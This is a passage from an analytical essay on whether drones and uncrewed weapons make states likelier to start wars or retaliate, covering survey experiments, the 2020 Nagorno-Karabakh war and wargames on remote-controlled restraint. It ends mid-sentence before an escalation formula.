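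American officials have long believed that removing soldiers makes a state more likely to start a fight. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces shot down Scott O'Grady, an American pilot, who hid for six days before his rescue became a major news story. Later that summer the United States lost a Predator drone over Bosnia, which drew far less attention. Walsh and Schulzke, who recount both incidents, wanted to know whether using drones instead of pilots also affects support for using force in the first place.

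Polls alone cannot show whether removing soldiers makes a state more likely to start a fight. American support for drone strikes ranged from 48 to 83 per cent in figures that the political scientist Sarah Kreps gave in 2014, but such polls do not measure how many people would have backed the same attack with soldiers. Kreps also found that support dropped when the question indicated that a strike was likely to harm civilians or might break international law, and she concluded that most polls understate these problems.

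Walsh and Schulzke ran experiments that compared drones directly with other kinds of force. In one, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults each saw five pairs of possible attacks and chose one from each pair. The attacks varied at random in the weapon, the target, the aim, the chance of success, the risk to civilians and the opinion of other countries and organisations. People preferred drone strikes to ground troops, but showed no statistically significant preference between drones and aircraft with a crew of two. Whether an attack used drones or ground troops mattered less to them than a high risk to civilians or a good chance of success.

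In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke had people read a news story about a planned American attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen that would use either drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. They ran it on a representative sample of 1,000 people and on 1,202 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. In the representative sample, the odds that a reader gave the attack the strongest possible support were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones. In the online sample, they were about 35 per cent lower. If half the readers would strongly support the drone strike, a 28 per cent fall in the odds would mean that 42 per cent would strongly support using paratroopers. Without adjustments for age, party and other characteristics, the result in the representative sample was weaker and statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

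Readers expected more American casualties with paratroopers than with drones. They did not expect drones to succeed more often or kill fewer civilians, which suggests that drones won extra support because they kept soldiers safe. *Prone to Drone*, a doctoral dissertation, reports similar results from its own experiments, in which people thought drones were less risky than ground forces and were more willing to support military action that used them.

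Hardly anyone in these studies cared whether the aircraft had a pilot. This is probably because American pilots have rarely died in recent wars, since the militants they bombed had few weapons that could reach them. If so, removing crews from aircraft should barely raise public support for intervention until an enemy starts shooting the aircraft down. Replacing infantry with ground robots like those Ukraine uses might raise support more, and so change the politics of intervention more than the Reaper drone did. Walsh and Schulzke did not test ground robots, however.

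### Would people choose a war they could avoid?

Greater support for a particular attack does not show that people would choose a fight over a peaceful solution. Critics of drones say people would make that choice, and call this a moral hazard. The term comes from insurance, where an insured person may take less care because the insurer will pay for the damage. Kreps and the philosopher John Kaag applied it to drones, arguing that a country that does not risk its own soldiers will use force too readily and foreigners will suffer for its mistakes.

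Walsh and Schulzke tested the idea on about 1,150 people, also from Mechanical Turk. Participants read a news story about a plan to use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge from militants. In half the stories, the US defence secretary was overheard saying that the alternatives, such as sending the Iraqis more weapons, would probably work. In the other half, he said they probably would not. If drones create a moral hazard, readers who expected a drone strike should have cared less whether the alternatives would work.

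Respondents asked about drones cared about as much as everyone else whether there was a workable alternative. With all three types of attack, having one cut the probability of support by between 10 and 20 per cent. The effect was a little weaker for drones than for ground troops, but the gap was well within the margin of error. With fewer than 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate moral hazard. It also tested voters rather than the leaders who order strikes, and a president may be more tempted than voters by an option that nobody at home will notice.

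Even the modest preference for drones over soldiers may be partly an artefact of how the experiments were designed. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) point out that leaders choose weapons to suit the conflict, and may use drones where ground troops would be in great danger. An experiment that changes only the weapon therefore compares options that a leader would seldom consider for the same job. In experiments designed to avoid this problem, they found no difference in support between drone strikes and ground troops. Walsh also worked on the earlier book. FORRT's replication database lists the result as a failed replication in its entry *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, but the newer experiments asked a somewhat different question.

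Other political scientists doubt that voters care mainly about casualties. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that Americans will accept quite heavy losses in a war they expect to win. In eight waves of surveys about Iraq, fewer than 5 per cent of respondents measured success by the number of American casualties. More than 70 per cent of Americans backed the invasion in 2003, although it plainly put soldiers at risk. Civilian deaths may also matter more to voters than American casualties. In an earlier experiment by Walsh, which Lawfare discussed, a drone strike that would kill civilians seemed to lose more support than a raid that would cause about 25 American casualties.

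If this is right, robots could still make war more popular, but mainly by making victory look more likely. If voters expected the robotic force to lose, risking fewer soldiers would do little to raise support for the war.

Nearly all of these experiments used American respondents, and most concerned attacks on militants. Klein and co-authors, who surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, note that there is little research on countries other than the United States. The experiments also did not cover opponents that could bomb the respondents' own cities. Such bombing would bring back many of the losses that using machines had prevented.

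### Do leaders fight more, or fight differently?

Presidents' behaviour bears more directly on the question than voters' opinions do, but it is harder to interpret. Macdonald and Schneider (2017), in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, compared George W. Bush and Barack Obama during the war in Afghanistan. They estimated each president's appetite for risk from the verbs he used, a standard technique for profiling leaders. Bush scored as relatively willing to take risks and was readier to use crewed aircraft, while the more cautious Obama relied heavily on drones. In *How Will Trump Wage War*, a summary for Political Violence at a Glance, they put the number of drone strikes at around 50 under Bush and more than 500 afterwards.

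This comparison covers only two presidents, and other things changed besides who was in office. Walsh and Schulzke's history of the campaign shows that the increase began under Bush. The United States had never made more than four drone strikes a year in Pakistan before 2008, when it made about 36. That year it also loosened its rules to let operators attack groups of armed men who behaved like militants, without knowing who they were. Strikes in Pakistan peaked at about 122 in 2010. Obama's caution and the new rules may each explain part of the rise.

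A cautious president could prefer drones and still fight as often as before. Chavez and Gannon (2023) studied American military operations from 1989 to 2021 and found that unpopular presidents tended to use higher-tech forces. They argue that politically vulnerable leaders shift towards options that risk fewer lives and give civilians more control. This looks like substitution, with presidents using drones for jobs they would otherwise have given to crews or infantry. But the study covers only operations that took place, so it cannot show which of them would not have happened without the technology.

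The number of strikes that drones add depends on how many a state would have made with crews. If it makes 100 drone strikes and would have sent crews to make 80 of them, drones have added 20 strikes and removed the danger to crews from the other 80. If it would have sent crews to make only 10, drones have added 90.

The United States would have fought in Afghanistan in 2001 with or without drones. That October and November, drones fired about 40 missiles there, while crewed aircraft made more than 6,500 strikes. It is much harder to imagine American crews flying hundreds of bombing missions over Pakistan, where the United States was not officially at war. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, published one insider's recollection that drones gave policymakers options where they had previously had none, or none so simple. But some drone strikes may have replaced cruise missiles, which the United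 States used against al-Qaeda in Sudan and Afghanistan in 1998. Cruise missiles carry no crew either, so removing people from danger would not explain those drone strikes.

Erik Lin-Greenberg argues that removing soldiers leads to more fighting. In his book *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that drones widen "the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force", as he told MIT News. He calls this a moral hazard too, and says it can lead to more military confrontations. Vercesi's report on his talk at Boston University, also titled *The Remote Revolution* (2026), explains that Lin-Greenberg weighs this effect against another, which is that states retaliate less when they lose only a machine.

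About 100 countries now have military drones. Lin-Greenberg claims that leaders use force more readily with them in crises short of war, which is plausible. Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory in 2025, whereas an incursion by three Russian jets into Estonia that September was unusual enough to make headlines. But drones also usually cost less than jets, so the contrast does not show how much of the difference is due to the missing pilot. It is also weak evidence about decisions to start a full-scale war. Lin-Greenberg calls his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic".

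Simmons-Edler and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they forecast more frequent wars. Their mechanism could work. In the bargaining model, it does when the state making the demand cuts its costs of fighting by a larger share than its opponent does, or cannot tell how strong its opponent is. To test it on real states, researchers would have to find disputes in which a government considered using force and held back, then see whether such governments acted differently once they had robots. Governments seldom publish those deliberations. It is easier to study a state that acquired drones and then went to war over an old dispute, as Azerbaijan did in 2020.

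## What did the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war show about drones and the decision to fight?

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region of Azerbaijan whose population was mostly ethnic Armenian until 2023. Armenia and Azerbaijan began fighting over it in the late 1980s, and Armenian forces controlled it by the time Russia brokered a ceasefire in 1994. The region declared independence but never won international recognition. For the next 26 years the conflict was called "frozen", though shelling and occasional skirmishes continued. In June 2020, *The Weird And Worrying Drone War In The Caucasus* (Hambling, 2020) reported that both sides were arming themselves with increasingly advanced drones. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September, and the war lasted 44 days.

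### How Azerbaijan used its drones

Azerbaijan used drones alongside a crewed force of infantry, tanks and artillery, and its pilots flew about 600 sorties. Its armed drones were mainly Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, which fire small guided missiles and fly home, and loitering munitions, which circle until they have a target, then dive into it and explode. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, list 240 Israeli loitering munitions in Azerbaijan's arsenal, including 50 Harops and 100 SkyStrikers, but could not establish how many TB2s it had. The Armenian forces' drones were almost all small reconnaissance models.

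Azerbaijan attacked the Armenian air defences first. It had converted about 60 An-2s, old Soviet biplanes, to fly by remote control, and sent some of them towards the Armenian lines as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, the signals gave away their positions, and Azerbaijan struck them with loitering munitions and radar-seeking missiles. A Turkish electronic warfare system blinded other radars. Azerbaijan lost 11 An-2s, but its drones could then fly over much of Nagorno-Karabakh with little danger.

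The TB2 drones searched for guns, vehicles and troops, and either fired at them or passed their positions to artillery and loitering munitions. Most of the targets were behind the front. In Hecht's (2022) analysis of the photographic evidence, *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, artillery made up 38 per cent of the equipment that drones destroyed, trucks 28 per cent, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22 per cent. By the third week, Armenian troops at the front were running low on ammunition and reinforcements were not arriving, according to CACI Analyst (2021).

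### Machines and soldiers lost

Both governments published unreliable figures. Azerbaijan's defence ministry had announced 61 destroyed air-defence targets by 7 October, but cut the total to 27 two days later. The best public count comes from Oryx (2020), a group of researchers who include a vehicle or weapon only if they have a photograph or video of the loss. They leave out loitering munitions and do not count the An-2 decoys towards the totals.

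Azerbaijan first disclosed its military deaths in December 2020. The news agency AP reported that Azerbaijan had lost 2,783 soldiers, with more than 100 missing, and that Armenia's health ministry had counted at least 2,718 dead on the Armenian side. The table uses Hecht's later figures for deaths and Oryx's figures for equipment destroyed, damaged, abandoned or captured.

| Losses | Armenian side | Azerbaijan |
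|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 255 | 62 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 82 | 72 |
| Towed guns | 250 | None recorded |
| Rocket launchers | 84 | 2 |
| Surface-to-air missile systems | 39 | 1 |
| Trucks, jeeps and similar vehicles | 737 | 46 |
| All recorded equipment | 1,676 | 243 |
| Soldiers killed | Almost 4,000, including missing | At least 2,900 |

The Armenian side lost about seven pieces of recorded equipment for every one that Azerbaijan lost, but fewer than 1.5 soldiers for every Azerbaijani soldier lost. Part of the gap comes from the counting method, since Oryx relies on footage and nearly all the drones that filmed strikes were Azerbaijan's. Azerbaijan still lost 2,900 soldiers in the 44 days it took to win. That figure leaves out Syrian mercenaries, of whom between 250 and 540 died, depending on the source. Azerbaijan denies that they were present.

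Oryx's list also shows how much Azerbaijan relied on soldiers. Of the 1,676 Armenian equipment losses, 796 were captures, which required troops to reach the equipment, although drones may have helped by cutting off or frightening away its crews. Oryx attributes about 85 of the 146 destroyed tanks to the TB2, 23 to Spike anti-tank missiles and 13 to loitering munitions. The TB2's share may be too high, because some of its videos show strikes by another drone.

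Hecht counts 563 confirmed kills by drones, or 13 a day, which is three-quarters of all the destroyed equipment in the photographs. If drones also made three-quarters of the kills that Azerbaijan's president claimed without photographs, the rate rises to 22 a day. Either rate would be useful to a commander, but neither amounts to drones overwhelming an army.

### What won the war?

Rubin (2020), in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War*, argued that Azerbaijan's drones, probably helped by electronic warfare, forced Armenia to accept a humiliating ceasefire. Kofman (2020) was more restrained, calling the drones "a tactical sensation" but thought they mostly confirmed an old lesson about how vulnerable a large ground force with poor air defences is to airpower.

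Calcara and colleagues developed the sceptical view most fully. They argue that since the 1960s, radars and missiles have made the air so lethal that aircraft must hide from air defences, while air defences must find the aircraft without exposing themselves. They call this the "hider-finder" competition, and think it works the same way whether or not an aircraft has a pilot. Azerbaijan used some of the same drone models that defenders had shot down in Libya and Syria, so their design cannot explain why they did so much better in Nagorno-Karabakh.

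They attribute this to Armenia's weakness. Most of its missile systems dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not track small targets. Its radars and launchers shared little data, so one unit might detect a drone that another could have hit. The crews lacked skill, and commanders put air defences too far forward. By Hecht's account, the Armenians had only six Tor launchers, their only system that seriously threatened the TB2. Better equipment helped when it arrived, but it came too late and in too small numbers to change the outcome. Russian-supplied jammers disrupted the drones for four days, according to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, and Buk and Tor missiles probably brought down a few.

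Hecht agrees with Calcara and colleagues about the air defences but disagrees about hiding. They blame Armenian troops for moving in large groups, in the open and in daylight. Hecht replies that most of the terrain has no tall vegetation, and that drones found equipment even under camouflage nets and in small woods. Troops who stay hidden also cannot counter-attack or bring up reinforcements. He seems right, at least for an army that has to move, and the difficulty of hiding makes the lack of air defences matter even more.

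The battle that ended the war took place in fog, which prevented drones from attacking Armenian vehicles. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers marched for five days through forests and ravines and climbed cliffs to reach the city of Shusha, where some 2,000 Armenian troops had tanks and heavy artillery. The Azerbaijanis fought through the streets with rocket-propelled grenades and portable anti-tank missiles, supported by artillery, and took the city. Armenia then accepted a truce that Moscow brokered. Under its terms, the fighting stopped on 10 November, Armenia made large territorial concessions and about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers moved in.

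Drones had been destroying the defending army's guns, trucks and ammunition for six weeks before the battle for Shusha, so the battle does not show that drones were unimportant. Hecht judges that Azerbaijan could not have succeeded without drones but that they did not win the war by themselves. This fits the evidence better than Rubin's judgement. Hecht adds that nobody can calculate the drones' exact share of the victory from the available data.

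*The drone revolution?* argues that the sceptics and their opponents both look for one answer, when the effect of drones depends on the type of war, what the two sides want and which drones they have. Any one technology is likely to matter less in a conventional war, where armies bring many other weapons. In *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (2023), Calcara and colleagues again describe drones like the TB2 as an evolution that does not favour the attacker, because air defences can shoot them down.

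Armenia, which had few armed drones, turned to ballistic missiles. It reportedly fired Tochka and Scud missiles at Ganja, Azerbaijan's second-largest city, well outside the disputed region. Both sides otherwise used such missiles sparingly. CSIS suggests that both had few to spare and may also have wanted to keep the war from spreading. Azerbaijan reported that shelling killed 94 of its civilians.

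### Did drones reopen the conflict?

In *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* (2020), the political scientist Lyall argued that armed drones tempt governments to restart frozen wars, although they "do not cause conflict so much as they enable it". Drones are cheap enough to lose in large numbers, put no pilots at risk, and can quickly open up an opponent's defences. Leaders may feel more pressure to attack if they expect this advantage to be temporary. Lyall counted 20 countries with armed drones in 2020, up from eight in 2015. Of the next ten expected to acquire them, nine were in long territorial disputes or internal wars, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because countries with enemies are the most likely to buy weapons.

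The timing supports him. Azerbaijan bought the TB2 in 2020, perhaps as late as June. It fought a four-day skirmish with Armenia in July and went to war in September. Hecht finds that the TB2 was the only change to Azerbaijan's drone arsenal between the skirmish and the war. But a government that had already decided to attack would also have wanted better drones, so the decision could have led to the purchase.

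Azerbaijan had several other reasons to think it could win. In 2000 it spent $141 million on defence and Armenia spent $152 million. By 2020, after years of oil and gas revenue, Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million. Turkey supplied electronic warfare units, long-range artillery and skilled troops, and according to some sources, Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign. Wealth and Turkish help are only partly alternatives to Lyall's explanation, because Azerbaijan also used them to get its drones and learn to operate them.

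The "Four Day War" of April 2016 is a cause more independent of the TB2, because Azerbaijan fought it before it had that drone. Small Wars Journal argues that the government learned from that war that force could achieve its aims. Russia's position mattered too. It had a military base in Armenia but sold weapons to both countries, and when the 2020 war began it called for a ceasefire, as Army Recognition reported. Its forces jammed some Azerbaijani drones from the base but did not enter the ground war. If Azerbaijan had expected Russian troops to defend Nagorno-Karabakh, a few dozen TB2s would hardly have made an attack attractive.

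Little evidence suggests that Azerbaijan fought because drones would spare its soldiers. Its first ground attacks failed, and it kept attacking despite heavy casualties. The government also had a way to limit discontent at home without avoiding casualties. It published no military death toll until the war was over, while billboards in Baku showed videos of drone strikes on Armenian troops and equipment. In bargaining-model terms, drones seem to have raised Azerbaijan's chance of winning more than they reduced its losses from fighting.

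Armenia may not have noticed the change. After the July skirmish, an Armenian general boasted that his army had destroyed more than a dozen Israeli strike drones once considered indestructible. Loitering munitions have to fly up to their targets, within reach of ordinary anti-aircraft guns, whereas a TB2 can fire from up to 8 kilometres away. Hecht suggests that Armenia's defences were perhaps good enough against loitering munitions but not against the TB2. He also offers a simpler explanation, that Azerbaijan had used its loitering munitions sparingly and Armenia became overconfident after shooting some down. Either way, Armenia had reason to believe it could hold out, and so less reason to offer concessions.

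Calcara and colleagues do not refute Lyall, because they deliberately study how drones perform in battle, not their wider strategic effects. A government can still be tempted to fight with a weapon that fails against good air defences if its opponent has poor ones. Kofman points out in Russia Matters that drones give small and middle powers many of the benefits of airpower for much less money, and are spreading faster than the defences against them. Hecht likewise thinks the real revolution is strategic, for states like Azerbaijan that could not afford a full air force.

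The most likely reading is that Azerbaijan already wanted to attack and drones made the attack look winnable. Comparing it with states that acquired drones but did not restart their frozen conflicts would help test this, but Lyall's four examples, Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, are all wars that happened. The two camps recommend much the same remedy. The Modern War Institute, at the US military academy, argues that American aid should include counter-drone systems because drones are destabilising, and Calcara and colleagues think that air defences and trained crews from a stronger ally could rebalance a war in which drones play a large part.

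### From truce to peace talks

The truce left part of Nagorno-Karabakh in Armenian hands. Azerbaijan had its drones throughout but waited almost three years to take the rest, so having them did not by itself determine when it attacked. By 2023 Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and its peacekeepers did not stop the offensive that Azerbaijan launched on 19 September. The local Armenian forces accepted a ceasefire the next day. *Documenting Equipment Losses During The September 2023 Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (Janovsky, Mitzer and colleagues, 2023) notes that they agreed to surrender all their weapons.

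Azerbaijan said it had lost 192 soldiers, and the Karabakh authorities reported at least 200 dead, ten of them civilians, according to The Kyiv Independent. Together, that is about 390 deaths in roughly a day, compared with an average of about 155 soldiers killed a day in 2020. Nearly all of the region's ethnic Armenians then fled to Armenia.

In August 2025 the leaders of Armenia and Azerbaijan signed a joint declaration in Washington, and their foreign ministers initialled a peace treaty, which the two countries have not yet signed. Azerbaijan's foreign minister said in July 2026 that they had marked out nearly 13 kilometres of their border and could sign the treaty as soon as Armenia removed territorial claims from its constitution (Ashirov, 2026, *Azerbaijan says peace treaty with Armenia could be signed immediately*). The constitution's preamble refers to a Soviet-era document that calls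 for Armenia and Nagorno-Karabakh to reunite.

On 23 November 2026 Armenia published a draft constitution without that reference. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan needs at least six opposition votes in parliament to put it to a referendum, and he has promised to resign if voters reject it, according to *Armenia proposes new constitution in step towards peace with Azerbaijan* (Papachristou, 2026). The main opposition parties have so far refused to support the draft.

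## Do states hit back less hard when only a machine is lost?

When a rival shoots down a state's aircraft in a crisis short of war, the state's leaders must ignore the attack, protest or hit back. Erik Lin-Greenberg argues that they choose milder responses when the aircraft had no crew, a pattern he calls remote-controlled restraint. Once two armies are at war, as Armenia and Azerbaijan were in 2020, leaders rarely need to decide separately how to respond to the loss of one more drone.

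### Why a lost drone might matter less

A government may retaliate to prevent the next attack, either by destroying the weapons used in the last one or by showing that attacks will be punished. A government that has lost more gains more from preventing another attack. Lin-Greenberg therefore expects leaders who have lost only a machine to see less need to damage the rival's forces and to worry less about looking weak.

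Governments also retaliate out of anger. An angry leader wants to punish the attacker for what it has already done, and experiments have found that anger makes people more willing to take risks. The loss of a machine gives leaders less reason to be angry than the death of a crew.

Drones are also easier to disown. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Moscow denied having lost any aircraft. A government can't do that when the other side is holding its pilot. After the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in 1960 and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the summit would very likely have continued if the aircraft had been a drone.

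A crew's death does not always lead to war. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969. The United States mobilised a large force but did not strike.

### Seven wargames

To test the idea, Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and ran seven wargames at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017 (*Game of Drones*, 2019). Each team of three to five played the planning staff of an American air operations centre. Half the players had worked with drones or in air defence.

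In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia had a territorial dispute with Dakastan, a fictional American ally. Katunia fired a missile at an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for its commander.

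None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes. One moved its reconnaissance flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another wanted to take the matter to the United Nations, threaten sanctions and have fighters escort later drones. The third chose a formal protest, a higher alert level and another reconnaissance flight. The fourth planned a show of force near the disputed region.

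All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. Two chose Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. Two of these teams also sent troops into Katunia to bring back the remains. Only one drone team considered a military operation to recover or destroy the wreckage, and only "if easy".

The teams that lost a crew did not simply pick the harshest option. In one team, a cyber officer wanted to move forces into position first and use weapons only if Katunia did not back down. An aviator wanted to immediately hit the type of missile launcher responsible, and an Army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of launchers or the command system behind them. The team agreed to strike one launcher site from inside Dakastani airspace.

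The players' conversations support both explanations for restraint. Drone teams joked about the loss, and one player suggested sending Katunia a bill. A colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But most of the discussion was practical. Two of the three crewed-aircraft teams talked about punishing Katunia, while all three wanted to weaken its forces.

Lin-Greenberg was less accurate in predicting that teams would say little about looking weak after losing a drone. Three of the four teams that lost one worried about it. They wanted to respond but thought they could do so without bombing anyone.

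Seven games are too few for the usual statistics. But if three of the teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed-aircraft games only once in 35 times. So chance is an unlikely explanation for the split, though we can't tell from so few games how large the effect is in general.

The design has more serious limits. Nobody played Katunia, so no team had to deal with a counter-attack. The players were planners, who don't have to think about voters as presidents do. Because the whole MC-12 crew died, the games could not separate the effect of having people aboard from the effect of losing them.

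### What surveys add

Lin-Greenberg followed the games with a survey experiment on 158 American military officers, in which the pilot of the crewed aircraft was killed, captured or rescued. On average, officers chose milder responses after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, even if the pilot survived.

Lin-Greenberg's doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), gives detailed results for 78 officers and 1,609 members of the public. They read that a rival had shot down either a U-2 spy plane or a Global Hawk drone in international airspace. They could choose no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force or a limited air strike on the missile site. The public figures below are for a militarily strong rival, the only kind the officers were asked about.

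| What the rival did | Officers choosing a strike | Officers choosing a strike or show of force | Public choosing a strike | Public choosing a strike or show of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot down a drone | 21% | 37% | 6% | 16% |
| Shot down a plane, pilot rescued | 32% | 53% | 15% | 34% |
| Shot down a plane, pilot captured | 26% | 68% | 19% | 48% |
| Shot down a plane, pilot killed | 57% | 81% | 23% | 48% |

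On a five-point scale from no action to a strike, the officers' average response was 3.1 when a drone was lost and 4.2 when the pilot died. Each group had only about 20 officers, so one person's answer moves a percentage by about five points. Almost as many officers wanted a strike after losing a drone (four) as after the pilot's capture (five). The pilot's death seems to have mattered most in the officers' decision to bomb.

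Members of the public also reacted to the danger the pilot had been in, and were twice as likely to choose military action when the pilot had been rescued as when the aircraft was a drone. Lin-Greenberg suggests that firing at a crewed aircraft reveals a willingness to kill, and that the pilot's survival may look like luck. This would explain why a state might retaliate hard without having lost anyone. Alnajar notes, for example, that Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences in February 2018 after losing an F-16 whose pilot survived.

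Some officers rejected the distinction between losing a crewed aircraft and losing an uncrewed one. One lieutenant colonel wrote that a death would be far more tragic, but that whether the aircraft had a pilot "should be immaterial to the policy response".

The result may also not apply as fully outside the United States. The 2016 survey behind CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* asked people to imagine that a rival had shot down one of their country's aircraft, and whether they would then shoot down the next military aircraft the rival sent into disputed territory. Among 259 Americans, 23 per cent approved if the aircraft they had lost was a drone and 64 per cent if it was crewed. Among 263 Indians, the difference was not statistically significant, and they were much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a drone. The researchers suggest that years of clashes with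 Pakistan may have made Indians more used to cross-border force. If so, restraint may be weakest between long-standing rivals, where it would be most useful.

### Incidents between real states

Russia's contrasting responses to Turkey's two shootdowns in 2015 are the usual example of restraint. The incidents differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew, so the comparison is less clean than "a grim A-B test", as The World calls it.

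Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone in June 2017, although it had earlier avoided firing on crewed Iranian aircraft that crossed its border. Iran made no public comment on the loss. A month before, Iranian officials had threatened to strike Pakistani territory after militants based in Pakistan attacked Iranian security forces.

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Strait of Hormuz. According to CSIS, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the drone had entered Iranian airspace, but the US military denied it. The drone cost $130 million, far more than many crewed aircraft, but President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard and that a pilot would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack. Trump also said he had called off air strikes at the last moment because they would have been disproportionate.

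In March 2023, according to the United States, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing the drone's operators to bring it down in the water. Russia denied the collision. The United States protested, published the drone's video and kept flying surveillance missions in the region, but did not use force against Russia.

The clearest counterexample comes from 2026. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February, and by late May a nominal ceasefire was in place. Iran then shot down an American MQ-1, the same type of drone as in the wargames. American fighters bombed Iranian air defences, a ground control station and two attack drones. Iran fired ballistic missiles towards American troops in Kuwait, but US forces shot down two of them and no Americans were hurt (Gambrell, 2026, *US bombs Iranian military sites and Tehran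 targets American troops in Kuwait*).

On 8 June Iran shot down an American Apache helicopter near the Strait of Hormuz. A drone boat rescued its two crew members, in what PBS described as the first known American operation of its kind. The United States struck Iran again in what it called "a proportional response", and Iran retaliated against American installations in neighbouring countries, according to The Aviationist (2026). This exchange was similar in kind to the one that followed the loss of an uncrewed machine.

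These events don't refute remote-controlled restraint. The US military listed the lost MQ-1 as only one of several Iranian actions it was answering, and said that the targets threatened shipping. Perhaps it would have hit back much harder if the Apache's crew had died. The same president had refrained from bombing Iran over a far more expensive drone in 2019, but by 2026 the two countries were already at war, so bombing Iran again no longer crossed the threshold between peace and war. The absence of a crew seems to restrain leaders most when their countries are not yet at war.

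### Repeated losses and robotic armies

Lin-Greenberg's games and surveys each covered the loss of a single unarmed surveillance aircraft. He accepts that repeated attacks could bring harsher responses, especially if the losses hamper a state's operations, and that a state with few drones may reach this point sooner. Five lost drones are less than 2 per cent of a fleet of 300 but a quarter of a fleet of 20.

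The Houthi movement, which controls much of Yemen, has repeatedly shot down American Reaper drones since November 2023. In the spring of 2025 it shot down seven in about six weeks, each worth roughly $30 million. The United States was bombing the Houthis at the time, but it had started that campaign because of their attacks on shipping, not the lost drones. There is no good way to tell whether the losses made the bombing heavier.

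Retaliation may not stop the losses either. In September 2026, three months after the American strikes, Iranian forces brought down at least two more MQ-1s within days, according to CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days*.

No experiment has tested a state whose whole army is robotic, so what follows is extrapolation. Losing one Predator barely weakens the United States. A state that holds its front with machines loses fighting strength whenever it loses them, and it has the same practical reason to destroy the enemy's weapons as a state with a crewed army. One wargame player joked that Katunia was "helping us out" by getting rid of old drones, but players would not see the loss of machines guarding the capital that way.

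Anger might stay lower because no one would have died. But a government can also be angry about losing territory or about public humiliation. States are therefore probably more likely to hold back after losing a few drones on the edge of a crisis than after losing the main body of a robotic force.

Leaders can treat a lost drone as minor partly because losing a crewed aircraft would be worse. If neither side had crews to lose, governments would have to distinguish minor attacks from major ones in some other way, perhaps by the number of machines destroyed or by what those machines were protecting. The two sides might disagree about which attacks were major.

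### Being attacked by a drone

Remote-controlled restraint describes how a state responds when it loses a drone. A state attacked by a drone is in a different position. The attacker risks no crew, but the people under the drone are as exposed as they would be under a jet, and a government whose citizens have died has little reason to care that the aircraft had no pilot aboard.

*The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, nevertheless argues that a drone attack offends the target state's honour less and so provokes it less. The evidence for this is weaker. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Polish and allied aircraft shot down several of them, and nobody died. Poland called for consultations with its NATO allies, which sent more aircraft to the alliance's eastern flank, but neither Poland nor its allies attacked Russia.

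The restraint had other possible explanations. The drones had done little damage, it was disputed whether Russia had sent them on purpose, and few governments want to bomb a nuclear power. Later that month, three Russian jets entered Estonian airspace. NATO fighters intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, according to MIT News, and Estonia called for the same kind of consultations as Poland had. The allies used more force against the drones than against the jets, but the political response to both was similar.

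India and Pakistan exchanged large-scale drone attacks in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir on 7 May. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones across the border on the night of 8 May, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones. On 10 May the two countries attacked each other's air bases and agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

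The drones may have given both governments a milder response than another round of missiles. They may also have kept the exchange going until the attacks on the air bases. The order of events fits either reading, but it does show that neither side could rely on drones to keep the fighting at a low level, even for two days.

A failed drone attack can also bring retaliation. On 5 June 2026 the United States shot down four Iranian drones heading for the Strait of Hormuz, then bombed Iranian radar sites, according to the Associated Press's *US shoots down Iranian drones near Hormuz, launches retaliatory radar strikes* (2026).

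### More incidents, each less likely to climb

Even if each lost drone carries less risk, states may lose many more of them. Leaders are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into dangerous places, which is the moral hazard discussed earlier, and defenders are more willing to shoot them down. Lin-Greenberg asked his 78 officers what they would do about an armed aircraft that was approaching a coalition base and not answering the radio. Only 10 per cent thought shooting it down could be appropriate if it was a crewed Su-25 attack jet, compared with 51 per cent if it was an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone, although the scenario presented both as the same threat. One officer reasoned that destroying a drone would send a clear message without killing anyone.

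If each of n incidents has a chance q of escalating, and the incidents are independent, the chance that at least one escalates is:

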